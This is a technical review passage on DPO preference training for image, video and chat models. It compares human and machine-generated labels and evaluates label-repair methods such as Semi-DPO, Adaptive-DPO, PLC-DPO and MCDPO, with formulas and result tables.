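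Methods designed for random errors did not help with Qwen's labelling errors. Label smoothing, the technique behind conservative DPO, scored 21.64 on the mixture with Qwen's labels, and a method that guards against the worst plausible noise scored 21.63, both below plain DPO's 21.71. When the researchers replaced Qwen's errors with random flips of 20% of the labels, plain DPO fell to 21.49 and both methods scored higher. That fits the theory, in which assuming a single flip rate cannot correct errors biased in one direction.

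However, those flip results come from an earlier version of the paper. In the current version, plain DPO scores 21.56 with half of the labels corrupted, which is higher than its score in the earlier version with only a fifth corrupted. Scores can apparently shift by several hundredths of a point for reasons unrelated to the labels. The main table averages over 15 random seeds, but these seem to vary the generation of test images rather than the training, so its small differences call for the same caution.

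### The effect of choosing the pairs by PickScore

Each pool's 5,000 pairs were the ones that PickScore ranked highest, which removes many ambiguous pairs. The human labels in the main test are therefore cleaner than ordinary Pick-a-Pic labels. PickScore was also one of the measures used to evaluate the results.

Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,000 randomly drawn Pick-a-Pic pairs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore was 21.67 for the 1,250 human labels, 21.69 for the uncorrected mixture, and 21.75 for both the corrected mixture and the 5,000 human labels. With PixArt-Σ, a transformer-based generator, the scores were 22.34, 22.57, 22.58 and 22.67, in the same order. On PixArt-Σ, Qwen's labels helped considerably even without correction. The correction added almost nothing to PickScore, but it raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked first by ImageReward from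 22.2% to 28.7%.

Adding more machine labels didn't help plain DPO or the corrected version. The team kept the 1,250 human labels fixed and increased the number of Qwen's labels from 3,750 to 98,750. Plain DPO's PickScore went from 21.71 to 21.69 and the corrected version's from 21.91 to 21.89, with small rises in between. Qwen's errors are not the only possible reason, because the extra pairs came from further down PickScore's ranking, and DPO with human labels on every pair also got worse as the pool grew.

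### Labels from scorers

Pham and colleagues did not use scorers such as PickScore as labellers because they wanted to know what a developer can do with few human labels. Relabelling Pick-a-Pic with PickScore still relies on human labels, since it replaces one user's click with a prediction learned from other users' clicks.

Diffusion-DPO already proposed machine labels, both from scorers trained on preferences and from models such as CLIP that were not. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* gathers all the Pick-a-Pic images made for the same prompt, scores each in advance, and trains on whole lists instead of relabelling the pairs. The scorer can compare images that no user saw side by side, which users' clicks don't cover.

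### Video: people against a scorer and GPT o3

The video study by Wu and colleagues also compares human labels with labels from GPT o3, a general model from OpenAI, and from VisionReward, which also scored the results. People and GPT o3 labelled the videos both as a whole and one second at a time.

| Labeller | Accuracy against people | Fit to the prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
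|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| People, whole videos | – | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| VisionReward, whole videos | 62% | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| GPT o3, whole videos | 53% | 0.759 | 0.284 | 0.506 | 0.621 |
| People, each second | – | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| GPT o3, each second | 70% | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |

The experiment varied the amount of data as well as the source of the labels. The models labelled pairs made from about 55,000 videos, 5.5 times as many as people labelled second by second. Human labels still gave better results on nearly every measure, even though VisionReward graded the model trained on its own labels. GPT o3 came close to matching human labels only when it judged one second at a time. It was right 70% of the time on single seconds and 53% of the time on whole five-second videos,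 so dividing the task into smaller questions improved label quality more than switching from VisionReward to GPT o3 did.

The human labels were also biased, in their case toward videos with little motion. In an earlier setup that generated the two videos in each pair independently, DPO on human labels cut the motion score from 0.680 to 0.535. Video generators make fewer visible mistakes when little moves, and people tended to prefer a clean, nearly still clip to a lively one with distorted limbs. Wu and colleagues removed most of this effect by generating both videos from the same partly noised real clip, so that the two had similar motion and people had to choose on other grounds.

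### Chatbots: GPT-4 Turbo against users of Chatbot Arena

In one language-model study, DPO on machine labels led to a higher benchmark score than DPO on human labels. The GAIR dataset used by Devanathan and colleagues has labels from both people and GPT-4 Turbo for the same 5,240 conversations. The human labels come from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, who used about 13,000 different IP addresses. Zephyr-7B scored 6.99 on MT-Bench after DPO on GPT-4 Turbo's labels and 6.72 after DPO on the human labels.

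GPT-4, the judge on MT-Bench, might favour a model trained on labels from the related GPT-4 Turbo. In one example, both models wrongly gave the cost of some books as $270 instead of $280, in almost the same words, but GPT-4 gave 6 points to the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels and 4 to the other. Three in-house annotators therefore compared 160 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. By majority vote, the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels won 63 comparisons and lost 46, with 51 ties. Self-preference by the judge is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the human result is weak, because a split at least this uneven among the 109 decided comparisons would occur more than one time in ten if the models were equally good.

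The order reversed under IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss. The model trained on human labels scored 5.48 and the one trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels scored 5.13, but both were far worse than Zephyr-7B before training (6.75), so this only compares two failed runs. The settings mattered more than the labeller. When Devanathan and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for the human labels, DPO reached 7.18 and IPO 7.11. Both scores were above the best result with GPT-4 Turbo's labels, for which they did not tune $\beta$. Randomly flipping half of GPT-4 Turbo's labels did not lower the score, so better judgement can't explain its lead under DPO.

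### When a machine label beats a single vote

There is still a good reason to expect machine labels to win sometimes. As before, let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the majority favourite in every pair, and $m$ the probability that a machine identifies it. One randomly chosen person identifies it with probability $p$, so the machine gives the better label whenever $m$ is larger than $p$. Neither number is directly visible in data with one vote per pair, but the machine's agreement with a random person minus the agreement between two random people is

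$$\big[mp+(1-m)(1-p)\big]-\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]=(m-p)(2p-1)$$

The result is positive exactly when $m$ is larger than $p$. In this simple model, a machine label is better than one person's vote if the machine agrees with people more often than they agree with each other.

If PickScore matches 74% of users' choices between two Pick-a-Pic images, its labels are better than single votes as long as the majority share is below about 85%. On newer images, single votes are probably better, since PickScore matched 66% of the human choices in HPDv3, where agreement between annotators averaged 76.5%. Agreement among models cannot replace this comparison with human choices. *TaP* (2025) reports that language models labelling 300 pairs of responses agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, clearly more often than people did. But the models often agreed with people only about 80% of the time,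 so they shared some tendencies that people did not.

Which labels work better also depends on the size of the dataset. With $p$ at 0.8, $m$ at 0.9 and errors scattered at random, single votes would require about 1.8 times as many pairs as machine labels for the same precision. But if all of the machine's errors fall on one kind of picture, such as paintings, adding pairs doesn't correct them, whereas a model can still learn the right order from votes that are right 80% of the time on every kind of picture. Machine labels with consistent errors are therefore most competitive in small datasets, and human votes with scattered errors gain on them as the dataset grows.

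### Sending some pairs to people

Mixed labelling is meant to combine the advantages of human and machine labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have a language model label every pair, then look for its likely mistakes. They train a reward model on these labels and sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label. The method keeps labels with strong support and flips those the reward model contradicts most strongly, which are probably wrong, without human review. People label pairs from the uncertain region next to the flipped ones in this ranking. The corrected labels and the best-supported machine labels are then used to train the next reward model, and the process repeats.

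On Anthropic's HH dialogues and on Reddit summaries, mixing human and machine labels matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained with DPO on the mixed labels even outperformed models trained on human labels alone. Departing from the human labels should not have helped if they were all correct. The mixed procedure may have replaced some wrong human labels, which HH certainly contains, or it may have favoured clearer pairs.

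The method is poor at catching systematic bias, because a reward model trained on a biased labeller's choices learns the bias too. If the labeller nearly always prefers longer answers, the reward model will strongly support those labels, and they will fall in the group that people barely check. Xu and colleagues show people a small sample from that group, less than 0.1% of the data, to confirm that the labeller understands the task. A sample of that size would reveal a gross misunderstanding but could easily miss a bias confined to a tenth of the pairs.

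DeDPO chooses pairs for human labelling at random. Many of the human labels therefore go to pairs that the machine already labels correctly, but the random sample also reveals errors in pairs where the machine's confidence appears high. A developer could divide the human labels between a random sample, to measure the bias, and doubtful pairs.

People and models can also work on the same pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used several methods to relabel pairs that had verified answers. People without help from language models matched the verified labels 81% of the time on what appear to be the objective tasks and 76% on the others. Language models guided by human labels reached 87% and 77%. The gain on objective tasks makes sense, because a model with tools can check a fact or run code that an annotator would have to take on trust. The gain was only one point on questions of taste, where there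 is nothing to look up. When the models also received retrieved examples suited to each case, they reached 93% and 84%, so examples seem to help with matters of taste where checking facts does not.

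## Repair experiments: what cleaning the labels changes

Some researchers try to find the bad labels in a dataset and drop them, reverse them or give them less weight, then compare DPO training on the repaired data with DPO training on the original labels. Every such method depends on a guess about what is wrong with the labels, so a repair experiment also tests that guess. But a repair usually has other effects that could raise the final score. It may leave easier pairs, make the training steps larger or bring the labels closer to a scorer's ratings.

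The repairs also start from labels that can already improve a model. Wallace (2024), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, trained SDXL on 851,000 unrepaired Pick-a-Pic pairs. In human evaluations, the trained model beat both the original SDXL and a larger version with an extra refinement model.

### Semi-DPO: relabelling outwards from a clean core

Liu and colleagues blame most of the trouble in Pick-a-Pic on pictures that win on one quality and lose on another. Their method, Semi-DPO, handles such pairs in five steps:

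1. The pairs on which all five scorers agree with the user's choice, about a fifth of the data, form the clean set.
2. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO trains a first model on the clean set alone.
3. This model labels the remaining pairs separately at each noise level. The sign of its DPO margin determines the winner, and the size of the margin serves as its confidence.
4. Training uses only the labels whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The threshold varies with the noise level because the model labels more accurately at some levels than at others.
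5. The next model trains on the clean set and the accepted labels together, then relabels the rest, and the cycle repeats.

The users' own choices on the other four fifths of the pairs play no part after the first step.

Labelling by noise level is meant for pairs like the two ice cream pictures. A diffusion model settles a picture's layout while there is still a lot of noise, and its fine texture near the end. The first model could therefore favour the picture with the river at high noise levels and the one without smeared windows at low levels, so that training can use both preferences from a single pair. The labels may not divide this way, because the first model has been trained only on pairs on which the scorers agreed.

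The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts. MPS was not one of the five scorers used to choose the clean set.

| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 0.139 | 20.862 | 12.211 |
| DPO on all original labels | 0.339 | 21.308 | 12.739 |
| Semi-DPO, clean set only | 0.569 | 21.493 | 13.039 |
| Semi-DPO, one round of relabelling | 0.798 | 21.892 | 13.495 |
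| Semi-DPO, two rounds | 0.816 | 21.945 | 13.514 |

Training on the clean set alone worked better than training on the full dataset. This is the more direct evidence about the labels, because training used the ordinary loss and every label was still a user's own choice. But keeping only pairs on which the scorers were unanimous also selects pairs in which one picture is obviously better, so the discarded labels may have been close calls rather than mistakes. The first round of relabelling gave another large gain, and the second added little.

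Liu and colleagues also varied the committee of scorers. When they selected the clean set with only the CLIP Score and the Aesthetic Score, the first model's MPS was 10.399. It rose with each scorer they added, reaching 10.554 with all five. These figures are not comparable with those in the table. Each added scorer can only shrink the clean set, so the benefit of stricter selection outweighed the loss of pairs.

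Results on compositional benchmarks, which test whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for, are less clear. On GenEval, Semi-DPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the 43.0% of ordinary DPO to 47.3%, but SDXL only from 58.0% to 58.4%. On T2I-CompBench++, a similar benchmark, SDXL did worse with Semi-DPO than with ordinary DPO on four of the seven measures:

| SDXL on T2I-CompBench++ | DPO on original labels | Semi-DPO |
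|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.694 | 0.662 |
| Shape | 0.531 | 0.508 |
| Texture | 0.613 | 0.573 |
| Position in the plane | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| Position in depth | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| Number of objects | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| Complex prompts | 0.353 | 0.373 |

Untrained SDXL scores 0.583 on colour and 0.521 on texture, so Semi-DPO still improved both. But its gain was over a quarter smaller than ordinary DPO's on colour and more than 40% smaller on texture. The original labels apparently contained useful information about these qualities that the repair discarded.

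### Adaptive-DPO: less weight for suspect pairs

Adaptive-DPO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, keeps every label as it is but reduces the influence of suspect ones. It relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn the patterns that most labels support before they memorise the exceptions. If a partly trained model's prediction still differs from a label, or keeps changing, the label may be a mistake or reflect a minority preference.

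To detect this, the method compares $M$ versions of the model, namely the current one and running averages of earlier ones. Let $m_j$ be the DPO margin of a pair under version $j$, and $\bar m$ the average margin. The method then computes

$$b = 1 - \frac1M\sum_j \sigma(\rho\,m_j), \qquad v = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_j (m_j-\bar m)^2, \qquad W = \frac{1}{1+k\,b\,v}$$

The first number, $b$, is close to 1 when the versions favour the recorded loser and close to 0 when they favour the recorded winner. The variance $v$ is large when the versions disagree. $W$ is the weight of the pair in the loss, and $\rho$ and $k$ are constants. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, $k$ is 10, so a pair with $bv = 0.1$ has half the normal weight. The loss also uses a larger margin for trusted pairs, but this contributes little.

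Zhang and colleagues call the two quantities "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", although neither uses information about annotators. One drawback of multiplying them is that a label keeps its full weight if the margin against it is exactly the same in all versions, because $v$ is then zero. This should be rare, since margins usually drift during training. In a test with artificially flipped labels, pairs with a higher $bv$ were more often flipped ones.

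The next table shows results on the unaltered second version of Pick-a-Pic. Each cell gives the average ImageReward score, followed by the average PickScore.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 / 20.58 | 0.51 / 22.10 |
| DPO | 0.16 / 21.05 | 0.87 / 22.62 |
| Robust DPO | 0.20 / 21.13 | 0.93 / 22.66 |
| Fine-tuning on the winners only | 0.31 / 20.88 | 0.59 / 22.35 |
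| DPO after a majority vote | 0.32 / 21.28 | – |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 / 21.35 | 0.95 / 22.77 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Adaptive-DPO nearly doubled DPO's gain in ImageReward, from 0.31 to 0.58. For SDXL, it raised the gain only from 0.36 to 0.44, and robust DPO nearly matched that. The SDXL results therefore offer little support for Zhang and colleagues' argument that methods for random noise cannot deal with real minority labels.

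Majority voting was a simpler repair, tested for comparison. Four scorers and the original user each had one vote on every pair, and ordinary DPO was trained on the majority labels. This achieved more than half of Adaptive-DPO's ImageReward gain over DPO on the original labels, although ImageReward and PickScore were used both to vote on the labels and to evaluate the results.

A method can identify suspect pairs well and still do harm if it reduces their weight in the wrong way. With a sigmoid formula in place of the one above, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.07 on ImageReward, lower than with ordinary DPO.

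### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

*PLC-DPO* describes a repair for language models that can also reverse a label or treat it as a tie. During training, the method takes each pair's scaled margin $u$, subtracts a running average over recent pairs and divides by their standard deviation. The result, $h$, measures how strongly the model supports the label compared with other labels. Three weights that add up to 1 follow from it:

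$$w_{\text{clean}} \propto a_1 e^{h/\tau_1}, \qquad w_{\text{flip}} \propto a_2 e^{-h/\tau_1}, \qquad w_{\text{tie}} \propto a_3 e^{-|h|/\tau_2}$$

The constants $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are starting weights, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how fast the weights respond to $h$. The corrected loss uses these weights to combine the DPO loss on the recorded label, the DPO loss on the swapped label, and a tie loss that is lowest when the margin is zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the early margins are uninformative. Later, the corrected loss gradually replaces it on pairs where one weight clearly dominates.

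With all five constants set to 1, a pair at $h = -1.5$ has a flip weight of 0.91, so training almost entirely reverses its label. This can happen even when the model favours the recorded winner. For example, if the average scaled margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has $h = -1.5$.

The flip weight is a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong. Flip weights made up 26.5% of the total when the researchers flipped 5% of the labels, and 47.0% when they flipped 30%. In the paper, they warn against reading the weights as an audit of the dataset.

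PLC-DPO still improved the results, winning an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Robust DPO came second with 55.5%. In a smaller ablation test on four benchmarks, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons, the version without ties 57.6%, and the version without reversals only 51.6%. Reducing the weight of doubtful pairs without reversing any gave a win rate of 53.4%.

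A test on MultiPref compared PLC-DPO's tie weights with real human disagreement. The average tie weight was 0.081 when the annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they preferred different responses and 0.100 when most of them called a tie. The order is right, but the differences are small, and the weight is low even for pairs that most annotators called ties. The test looked only at the weights, so it doesn't show that PLC-DPO learns better from annotators who disagree.

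### The choice of filter changes the taste

Repairing labels requires a standard for a good label, and different standards produce different models. The consistency filter in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* shows this. It keeps a Pick-a-Pic pair only if the winner's CLIP Score and VQAScore are at least as high as the loser's and its Aesthetic Score is not too far below the loser's. The filtered pairs train a scorer, which then labels new pictures for the generator. The researchers tried three limits on how far the winner's Aesthetic Score could fall below the loser's.

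| Allowed shortfall | Pairs kept | Aesthetic Score | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 511,840 | 5.772 | 45.66 | 21.49 |
| 0 | 101,573 | 6.390 | 45.77 | 21.61 |
| 0.5 | 168,539 | 5.945 | 48.39 | 21.69 |
| 1 | 201,885 | 5.750 | 48.62 | 21.47 |

The strictest rule produced the most attractive images but hardly improved GenEval, even though every winner it kept also matched the prompt at least as well as the loser. The scorer had learned mostly about visual appeal. The loosest rule improved GenEval but gave a slightly lower Aesthetic Score than using no filter. The researchers chose the middle rule because it balanced the two measures. Counting wrong labels could not have settled that choice, because it depended on how much they valued each quality.

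### When the same scorers clean and grade

Liu and colleagues chose their clean set with PickScore and ImageReward, among other scorers, and then reported gains on both. These gains may only mean that the trained model now produces more of what the scorers rate highly. If the scorers share a bias, the repair strengthens that bias in the model and raises its evaluation scores.

Some of the evidence suggests that the gains do not come only from copying the scorers. On MPS, which was not used in the filtering, Semi-DPO improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 2.5 times as much as ordinary DPO did, roughly the same ratio as on PickScore. Adding ImageReward to the committee raised the first model's ImageReward score by 0.030, while adding HPS or PickScore raised it more, by 0.052 and 0.064 respectively. Adaptive-DPO uses no scorers in training, so its gains cannot come from copying them.

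However, MPS is a weak check on shared biases because it also gives attractive faces higher scores. GenEval is a better check because it tests an image's content rather than its appeal. Its results support a real improvement for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but almost none for SDXL.

Scorers can also be wrong about a model trained without them. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the preferred images gave a higher ImageReward score than DPO, but they describe the fine-tuned model's pictures as low in quality. The DeDPO correction likewise did better on automatic scores than with Pham and colleagues' blind raters.

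The results for language models show a similar gap between judges. With Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO on 76.9% of the 80 Vicuna prompts according to the Skywork reward model, but on only 61.3% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. On AlpacaEval 2, the figures were 61.4% with Skywork and 56.8% with Claude, which judged a sample of 200 prompts. PLC-DPO came out ahead with both judges, but with so few prompts, its results under Claude are barely distinguishable from a tie, if at all.

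### What happens to minority tastes

None of these repairs can distinguish a mistake from an unusual taste. The label on the girl who used to be a cat, for example, records a minority's choice. Adaptive-DPO would probably reduce the weight of this label, and PLC-DPO might reverse it. Semi-DPO would discard the user's choice if even one scorer disagreed, then replace it with its own label. These changes help if the label was a random slip. But if a group of users consistently likes such pictures, as the test of personal weights by Bai and colleagues suggests some do, the repair removes their preference from the data.

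An alternative is to keep conflicting preferences and record where they conflict. MCDPO, a method by Jang and colleagues, gives every pair five marks instead of one. The first is the user's choice, and the others show which picture wins on the Aesthetic Score, CLIP Score, HPSv2 and PickScore, with ties allowed. The generator receives these marks as extra input during training. For the ice cream pair, it would learn that the picture with the river wins on fit to the prompt and loses on looks. When generating a new picture, a user can ask for a win on all five or only on some.

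To test this, Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on equal-sized sets of pairs, each selected in a different way. A pair counts as conflicting if the five marks don't all favour the same picture. The table shows how often the trained model's picture scored higher than the original model's on two scorers that had supplied none of the marks.

| Method and pairs | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|
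| DPO, random pairs | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| DPO, pairs without conflict | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| DPO, conflicting pairs only | 56.6% | 61.9% |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 82.9% | 76.7% |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs only | 74.0% | 74.3% |

MCDPO learned far more from conflicting pairs than DPO did. But it did no better on MPS than DPO trained on the pairs without conflict, so keeping the other preferences neither lowered quality nor clearly improved it.

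Part of MCDPO's lead over ordinary DPO also comes from steering each step of generation towards what the method has learned about winners and away from what it has learned about losers, which doesn't depend on marking multiple qualities. A version with only the user's choice as a mark reached 73.2% on MPS, achieving more than half of the full method's improvement over DPO on random pairs.

The method helps people with minority tastes, but only to a limited extent. Someone who cares about fit to the prompt and not about looks can ask for that, whereas Semi-DPO offers only one compromise. Asking for a win on the Aesthetic Score alone, for example, raised the model's win rate on that score to 95.8% and lowered its rate on the CLIP Score to 49.3%. But a taste that none of the four scorers measures, such as a fondness for a particular kind of cat-like face, appears only in the user's own mark.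 Because the marks describe only the pictures, that taste is mixed with everyone else's. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the scorers' accuracy also limits the method.

*Calibrated Multi Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, 2025) also uses several scorers. Its method picks training pairs from Pareto frontiers, the sets of pictures that no other candidate beats on every score. This avoids adding the scores into one total, but the method is still meant to approximate a general preference, so it offers even less protection to people whose tastes differ from that preference.

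### What an improvement says about the original labels

In Jang and colleagues' test, a generator trained with DPO on conflicting pairs alone beat the untrained model, though by less than one trained on random pairs. If the conflicting labels were mostly wrong, this training should have made the generator worse, so they evidently carried useful information that ordinary DPO used inefficiently. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, report a similar result for language models. Pairs of nearly equal quality can destabilise preference training and harm the result, but they still hold useful information for a different training objective. A better score after filtering therefore does not prove that the removed labels were wrong.

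A repair can even work without identifying any bad labels. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, add a single term to the DPO loss. With $p$ as the model's current probability for the recorded winner, their loss, Poly-DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Poly}} = -\log p + \alpha(1-p)$$

and the weight of a pair becomes $(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$. Under ordinary DPO ($\alpha = 0$), a pair with $p = 0.1$, which the model ranks firmly against the label, has 1.8 times the weight of an undecided pair with $p = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 4$, it has only 0.84 times the weight. The change shifts training away from the labels that the model most strongly contradicts, whether they are wrong, unusual or merely difficult.

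On Pick-a-Pic, Poly-DPO beat ordinary DPO on GenEval by 6.87 points with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 2.32 with SDXL. On Li and colleagues' own dataset of a million image pairs, the best value of $\alpha$ was close to zero, where Poly-DPO becomes ordinary DPO. They conclude that good data makes a special loss unnecessary. The contrast suggests that Pick-a-Pic's labels are harder for DPO to learn from, but the new dataset also has sharper pictures from newer generators. Its labels also come from vision-language models, and labels that consistently follow a model's bias could be as easy to learn as correct ones.

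A direct test would be to show several new people the pairs whose labels a repair had reversed. If nearly all of them agreed with the new label, as they probably would for the sinking Titanic, the original label was a mistake. If nearly all agreed with the user's original label, the repair introduced an error. If they split, as people did over the cat girl, the repair replaced a minority's taste with the majority's.
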